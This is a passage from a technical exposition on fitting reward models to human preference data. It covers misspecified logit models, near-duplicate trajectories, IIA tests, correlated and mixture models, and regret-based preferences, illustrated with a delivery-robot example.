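Well-chosen questions and a careful fit make the estimate precise, but it can still be an estimate of the wrong quantity. If people do not choose as the multinomial logit model assumes, the fitted weights still converge as answers accumulate, but to values that depend partly on which questions the designer asked.

### The closest wrong model

Let q(i) be the true probability that people pick trajectory i from a set, and p(i) the model's probability at weights w. As the number of answers grows, the average loss for the set tends to

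−Σ q(i) log p(i) = −Σ q(i) log q(i) + Σ q(i) log[q(i)/p(i)].

The first term on the right does not depend on w. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model matches the true probabilities and positive otherwise. Maximum likelihood therefore converges to the weights that minimize this divergence, averaged over sets in proportion to how often each appears. The loss is as convex as before, and checks of rank or conditioning cannot detect a wrong model.

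Suppose customers dislike any detour but hardly care how long it is, so their true rewards in set A are 0 for the standard route, −1 for the short detour and −1.2 for the long one. A linear reward can represent these preferences only through the sum w₁ + w₂. The designer asks two pairwise questions, one comparing the standard route with the short detour and the other comparing the two detours.

| Share of questions about the standard route | Fitted w₁ + w₂ |
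|---|---|
| 100% | −1.00 |
| 90% | −0.91 |
| 50% | −0.58 |
| 10% | −0.27 |
| 0% | −0.20 |

More answers shrink the standard error, but the estimate still converges to a value that depends on the design. The usual standard error is also slightly wrong, because it assumes that the covariance of the gradient equals the curvature J. Using J⁻¹VJ⁻¹, where V is the observed covariance of the gradient, gives the right uncertainty about the limit, but the limit is still not the customers' reward.

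*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) instead defines the closest model by the scores whose differences best fit the log odds for every pair of items by least squares, with equal weight on each pair. The target then does not depend on how often each pair appears. In the example, the same idea gives −0.60 for any mix that includes both questions.

A missing or misleading feature can distort the limit too. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every question pairs a large red box with a small blue one, and the person wants the large one. A model that scores only colour fits these answers perfectly but then prefers a small red box to a large blue one. The paper proposes asking for a short reason with each answer and training the model to explain the preference by that reason.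 A model trained this way was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the baselines when conditions changed like this.

### Duplicate trajectories

Near-copies cause the best-known failure of independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two routes are equally good, the model gives each a probability of 1/2. If we add a copy of the second route that differs only in which lane the robot uses, the model gives each of the three routes 1/3, so the first route's probability falls although it hasn't changed. A customer would more plausibly still choose the first route half the time and split the other half between the two versions of the second.

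The model assumes that each trajectory gets its own independent Gumbel draw, so a copy of the second route gives that route another chance to be chosen. In reality, whatever makes a person favour a route on a given day also makes them favour its copy.

This mistake appears in the fit as a preference. Let a feature x be 0 for the first route and 1 for both copies, and suppose people split 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The fitted weight on x is then −log 2 = −0.69, because people choose the first route twice as often as each copy, even though they do not care about x. Fitting only pairwise choices would give a weight of 0, and fitting equal numbers of pairs and triples would give −0.35. With triples alone, the standard error is about as large as the 0.69 bias after 8 picks and a sixth as large after 300.

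Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, argue that the problem is worse for trajectories than for the consumer goods that economists study, because a continuous space of trajectories is full of near-copies. Their model divides each trajectory's exponentiated reward by its total similarity to the trajectories on offer:

P(pick i) is proportional to exp(w·Φᵢ)/Dᵢ, with Dᵢ = Σⱼ exp(−‖Φᵢ − Φⱼ‖²/(2σ²)).

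For two exact copies and one very different route, the values of D are 2, 2 and 1, which give the split of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If all the trajectories are far apart relative to the bandwidth σ, every D is close to 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary one. The similarity measure can also use features that do not affect the reward, such as which side of an obstacle a path passes on.

This correction divides by Dᵢ, which does not depend on w, so it only adds a known constant, −log Dᵢ, to each reward. The loss therefore stays convex in w and has the same null directions as in the ordinary model. Bobu and colleagues choose the bandwidth σ by maximizing a sum of log similarities, but the printed formula includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, so the sum grows without limit as σ shrinks to zero. Leaving out that term, a standard step in density estimation, generally fixes the problem.

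In the user study, people chose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% of 40 people went left. With one good path on the left and three similar ones on the right, 15 of 37 people (41%) went left. Given the first result, the ordinary model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and the corrected model predicts 47.5%. A chi-square test rejected only the ordinary model's prediction at the 5% level, but it treated the 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in the first group raises the p-value to about 0.08, so the study supports the correction but isn't conclusive.

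The correction helps only if people choose this way. Across 1,200 simulated sets of demonstrations from each model, inference was better with whichever model had generated the data. In an experiment with a robot arm, 12 people demonstrated how to carry a mug, and the fit compared each demonstration with a random sample of trajectories. In a task where the arm had to avoid a laptop, the corrected model's conclusions varied less than the ordinary model's between samples of up to 100 trajectories, but not between larger samples. When the fit pooled all 12 demonstrations, the ordinary model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary model's heavy reliance on the few demonstrations with unusual features, which makes it consistent but not necessarily accurate.

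### Testing for the failure

If independence of irrelevant alternatives holds, removing a trajectory from a set should not change the fitted weights. Hausman and McFadden (1981), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, turned this into a test, which *Econometrica* published in 1984:

1. Fit the weights to all the choices, which gives the estimate a.
2. Drop one or more alternatives, keep only the people who chose one of the others, and fit again, which gives the estimate b.
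3. Calculate T = (b − a)·[cov(b) − cov(a)]⁻¹(b − a).
4. Compare T with a chi-square distribution that has one degree of freedom for each weight that both fits can determine.

The covariance of b − a equals the covariance of b minus that of a, because a is the most precise large-sample estimate when the model is true. If b − a were correlated with a, some weighted combination of a and b would be more precise than a.

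They applied the test to 1,408 households' choices among an electric clothes dryer, a gas dryer and no dryer. Dropping "no dryer" left 961 households and nearly tripled the weight on operating cost, from −0.013 to −0.036, while the weight on purchase cost stayed at −0.016. The discount rate on future savings implied by the ratio of these weights fell from about 120% a year to 40%. The test statistic T was 20.9 with six degrees of freedom, well above the 1% critical value of 16.8. When they dropped the electric dryer instead, the weight on operating cost became positive and T rose to 94.1.

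Hausman and McFadden stress that the test can also reject when features are missing or badly measured. A large T therefore shows that the weights depend on the choice set, but not whether similar alternatives are the reason. In an exact calculation for 1,000 choices, the test's false-alarm rate was almost exactly as intended, but other researchers later found in simulations that tests of this kind can be unreliable in small samples.

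Reward learning allows a cleaner comparison because the designer controls which options people see. One group can choose from the full set and another from the reduced set, as in the path study. The two estimates are then independent, so the covariance of their difference is the sum of their covariances instead of one minus the other.

### Nested and mixed logit

Nested logit groups similar alternatives. Suppose trajectories 1 and 2 form a group and trajectory 3 stands alone. The value of the group is

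y = λ log[exp(r₁/λ) + exp(r₂/λ)],

and the person chooses between the group and trajectory 3 by the logit formula, with rewards y and r₃. Within the group, they choose by the same formula with rewards r₁/λ and r₂/λ. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary model. With three equal rewards, the probability of the lone trajectory is 1/(1 + 2^λ), which rises from 1/3 at λ = 1 to 0.41 at λ = 0.5 and approaches 1/2 as λ goes to zero.

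The model needs the right groups, and its loss is not convex. In the dryer data, grouping the two dryers gave λ = 0.36 with a standard error of 0.12, which is strong evidence against the ordinary model, the special case λ = 1. Hausman and McFadden also tried the implausible grouping of the gas dryer with no dryer. With that grouping, one of their tests rejected the ordinary model even more strongly, yet the grouped model's log-likelihood was far below the ordinary model's. A model's maximum log-likelihood cannot be lower than that of its special case, so the fit must have stopped somewhere other than the global maximum.

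Mixed logit instead gives each person their own weights and averages the logit probabilities over the population. Differences in weights alone can produce the duplicate pattern. If half the customers have a weight of 5 on x and half have −5, the first route wins 50% of choices against one rival and 49.5% when a copy of the rival is added. The population's choices therefore don't follow the logit model, even though each customer's do. Calculating the average usually requires numerical integration, and the loss may again be non-convex.

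### Correlated utilities and sets of three

A more general model lets the noisy rewards of all n items follow a joint normal distribution with means μ and covariance Σ. Items that appeal to the same people have positively correlated rewards. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise choices cannot determine this model for three or more items, no matter how many choices are collected.

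When the means are equal, both items in any pair are equally likely to be chosen, whatever the correlations. Choices among three items do depend on the correlations. Two near-copies and one distinct item are chosen about 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 of the time, whereas three unrelated items with equal variances are chosen equally often. In general, the probability that item i is chosen over item j depends only on (μᵢ − μⱼ)/σᵢⱼ, where σᵢⱼ is the standard deviation of the difference between their noisy rewards. There are n(n−1)/2 such probabilities for n items, but the model has n − 2 more unknowns than that, even after fixing the overall level and scale.

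Rankings of three items are enough. The proof is geometric:

1. Subtract the average of the three noisy rewards, which changes no choice. The remaining differences are a random point in a plane.
2. Three lines through the origin mark ties between pairs. They cut the plane into six wedges, one for each ranking, and the data give the probability of each wedge.
3. Stretch the plane until the distribution of the point is round. The probability on one side of a line gives the line's distance from the centre of the distribution.
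4. Once two of these distances are known, the probability of the region between the lines determines the angle between them.
5. The distances and angles determine the stretch, and hence the means and covariances up to scale.

With more than three items, overlapping triples share a pair, and the variance of that pair's difference puts them on a common scale.

The paper describes the necessary data as best-of-three choices, but its proof also uses pairwise probabilities to recover the rankings. These probabilities matter when there are only three items, because choices from the single triple give two independent frequencies, which cannot determine four unknowns. The designer must then also ask about pairs or collect full rankings.

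Cherapanamjeri and colleagues also bound the number of rankings needed to estimate every mean and covariance to within ε. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to n²/(ε²γ²⁴), where γ is a lower bound on the probability of any ranking of any three items. They show that the n²/ε² growth is unavoidable, since every pair must appear often enough. The dependence on γ makes the bound useless for planning a study. Three items have six possible rankings, so γ is at most 1/6 and 1/γ²⁴ is at least about 5 × 10¹⁸.

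The impossibility result is less severe when the reward is linear in known features. If people's weights are normal with mean m and covariance S, and the remaining noise in a comparison has variance 1, the probability of choosing one trajectory over another depends on m·x/√(1 + x·Sx), where x is the difference between their features. Choices with small x determine m, and choices with larger x then determine S, unless m is zero. Pairwise choices can therefore determine correlations that come only from differences in people's feature weights, provided that the comparisons vary enough.

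In the experiments, the models saw a user's ranking of four items and predicted the user's choice between two others. On synthetic data with equal means and strong correlations, the correlated model was right 79% of the time when trained on sets of three and 50% when trained on pairs, the same as ordinary logit. On real ratings of jokes, films and sushi, across 16 combinations of dataset and features, training on sets of three usually gave no improvement over ordinary logit, and never more than two percentage points. The correlated model trained on pairs did worse than ordinary logit in all 16, so adding correlations that the data cannot determine made predictions less accurate.

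### Several people with different rewards

When the answers come from a few distinct groups of people, a mixture model gives each group its own Plackett-Luce model and an unknown share of the answers. Fitting a single reward instead can completely hide a disagreement between groups. If half the customers prefer a flatter route by 2 units of reward and half prefer a shorter one by 2, the answers split evenly and the fit gives both routes the same reward, as if every customer were indifferent.

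Rankings do not always reveal the groups either. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer alternatives. Rankings of three alternatives are therefore not enough to identify a mixture of two groups. In the following example, calculated from their construction, an alternative's strength is the exponential of its reward, scaled so that the three strengths add up to 1.

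| Mixture | Share of answers | Strengths of routes 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| First | 30% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Second | 80% | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Second | 20% | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |

Under both mixtures, route 1 comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29% and last in 19%, and routes 2 and 3 are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings has the same probability under both. But in the first mixture both groups like route 1 best, while in the second a fifth of the answers come from people who usually rank it last.

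The general proof also makes all alternatives except one equally strong, so only that one's position matters. There are 2k − 1 positions, so the position probabilities of any 2k different groups must be linearly dependent. The proof shows that half the coefficients in this relation are positive and half are negative. Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation gives two different mixtures of k groups with identical predictions.

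Four alternatives are enough to identify two groups. For more groups, Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker property, generic identifiability, which means that identifiability can fail only on a set of parameter values with zero volume. It holds for m ≥ 6 alternatives if the number of groups is at most ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The bound permits up to two groups with six alternatives and up to six groups with eight. An earlier analysis of an Irish election fitted four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates. Neither positive result covers that case, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

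Myers and colleagues applied the generic condition to linear rewards for robots. To learn two rewards, they had people rank six trajectories at a time, although the result for four alternatives suggests that smaller sets might have been enough. In simulations with 100 pairs of experts and 15 rankings per pair, the error of the two-reward fit fell as rankings accumulated. The median error of a single-reward fit stayed roughly constant, while its mean error grew. The simulated rankings came from a two-reward model, so the comparison shows how much ignoring a mixture increases the error, but not how often real data contain one.

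They also ran two user studies. In a lunar-landing game, 24 people ranked trajectories under one of two instructions, to land softly or to stay in the air, and the learning algorithm did not see which instruction applied. In the study with the robot that shelves a banana, 26 people took part in pairs, and the algorithm did not know which member of a pair had given each ranking. In both studies, the fit predicted held-out rankings sooner when the sets were chosen by information gain than when they were chosen at random. The designer must still decide how many rewards to fit. Recording who gave each answer would help to separate the rewards of different people, but not those of one person in different moods or doing different tasks.

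### What people judge in a partial trajectory

So far we have assumed that people judge a trajectory by its summed reward, even if their noise or weights differ from the model's. Knox and colleagues question this assumption for segments that stop partway through a task. In one of their examples, one segment shows a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher summed reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

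Their alternative is regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let V(s) be the greatest expected future reward from state s. If actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)].

A segment's regret is zero if all its actions are optimal and positive otherwise. When outcomes are random, the definition uses the expected value of each action's outcome instead of the actual outcome, so buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average adds regret even if the ticket wins. The probability of preferring one segment to another is a logistic function of the difference between their regrets.

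Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policies if people prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time and are evenly split when regrets are equal. The segments to which no other segment is preferred more than half the time are exactly those with zero regret. Together they contain every optimal action in every state, which is enough to identify the optimal policies. This works even if people never make mistakes, which isn't true under the summed-reward model.

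Noiseless comparisons of single steps can fail to determine which trajectory has the higher summed reward, even when every outcome is certain. Suppose a robot can end its task in one step with reward −10 or in two steps with equal rewards. The two-step route is better if those rewards are −4 each and worse if they are −6 each. The single-step comparisons are the same in both cases, because −10 is the worst step either way.

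To test whether summed reward or regret better describes people's choices, Knox and colleagues taught participants the rewards in a driving game as amounts of money, then asked them to compare short segments. After removing inattentive participants, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. The average loss on held-out answers was 0.69 for random guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57% for the actual answer. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the car's situation more.

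The learned policies differed mainly when data were scarce. Both models always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but the regret model led to it more often with 18 to 90. Some of the data came from a second round designed to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than random driving without those data.

Regret is harder to fit because V depends on the unknown reward. V is the maximum expected return over all policies, so its slope changes wherever the best policy changes, and the loss may not be convex. Knox and colleagues approximate V with the value of the best policy in a fixed collection. The regret model also assumes that people recognize optimal behaviour, which is less likely in harder tasks.

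### Mistaking value for reward

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyzes the case where people anticipate the future but the analyst fits a model based on summed reward alone. In the paper's model, people judge a segment by its summed reward plus V(end). When segments start in the same state and outcomes are deterministic, this leads to the same choices as judging them by regret.

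Suppose people compare single steps from the same state, and their log odds equal the difference between the values V of the two resulting states. The fitted model sets these log odds equal to a difference in reward, so if the comparisons connect all the states, the fitted reward is V plus a constant. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then zero, and neither held-out answers nor goodness-of-fit tests can show that the model is wrong.

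The resulting behaviour can be very bad. Marklund and colleagues give an example with three states. A waiting state has reward 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with reward M. After the goal, it returns to the waiting state. For ε = 0.1 and M = 20, the values are:

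| | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting state | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 15.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.4 |
| Average per step, always moving on | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Average per step, staying in the intermediate state | −1 | 15.8 |

An agent that maximizes the fitted reward stays in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible policy. Fitting to longer segments produces a blend of reward and value, but this may not be much safer. Marklund and colleagues prove that even a small share of V causes the same failure if M is large and ε is small. They leave open how often realistic environments have this structure.

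The delivery robot could run into the same problem. A designer might estimate the weight of a "progress" feature, which complete routes cannot determine, by showing people clips that stop midway. If people prefer a clip because the robot will soon arrive, that weight will measure the distance and energy they expect the robot to save, and the fitted reward will count those savings twice.

### The case for the simple model

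Complete trajectories avoid this confusion. If two trajectories start in the same state, have deterministic outcomes and run to the end of the task, regret, anticipated value and summed reward all predict the same choices, because no future reward remains. A designer who shows whole delivery routes can therefore use the ordinary model without deciding which of these quantities people have in mind.

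The designer also partly controls how similar the trajectories in each set are. If they are clearly different, Bobu and colleagues' model is almost the same as ordinary logit. If near-copies are unavoidable, the model's correction for similarity is a modest change that keeps the loss convex.

Ordinary logit also needs fewer parameters. For 100 items, a correlated normal model has 5,150 parameters before normalization, compared with 100 for free scores and d for a linear reward. In the experiments of Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, ordinary logit predicted real choices between pairs about as well as the correlated model. Its loss is also convex, which avoids the kind of failed fit that Hausman and McFadden encountered with nested logit.

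A model can predict pairwise choices well and still choose a poor set of alternatives for a varied population. In the sushi data, the best two-item menu under ordinary logit was fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to please the same people. The correlated model replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, which is divisive but appeals to people who like tuna less. Its two- and three-item menus included the favourites of more people than logit's did.
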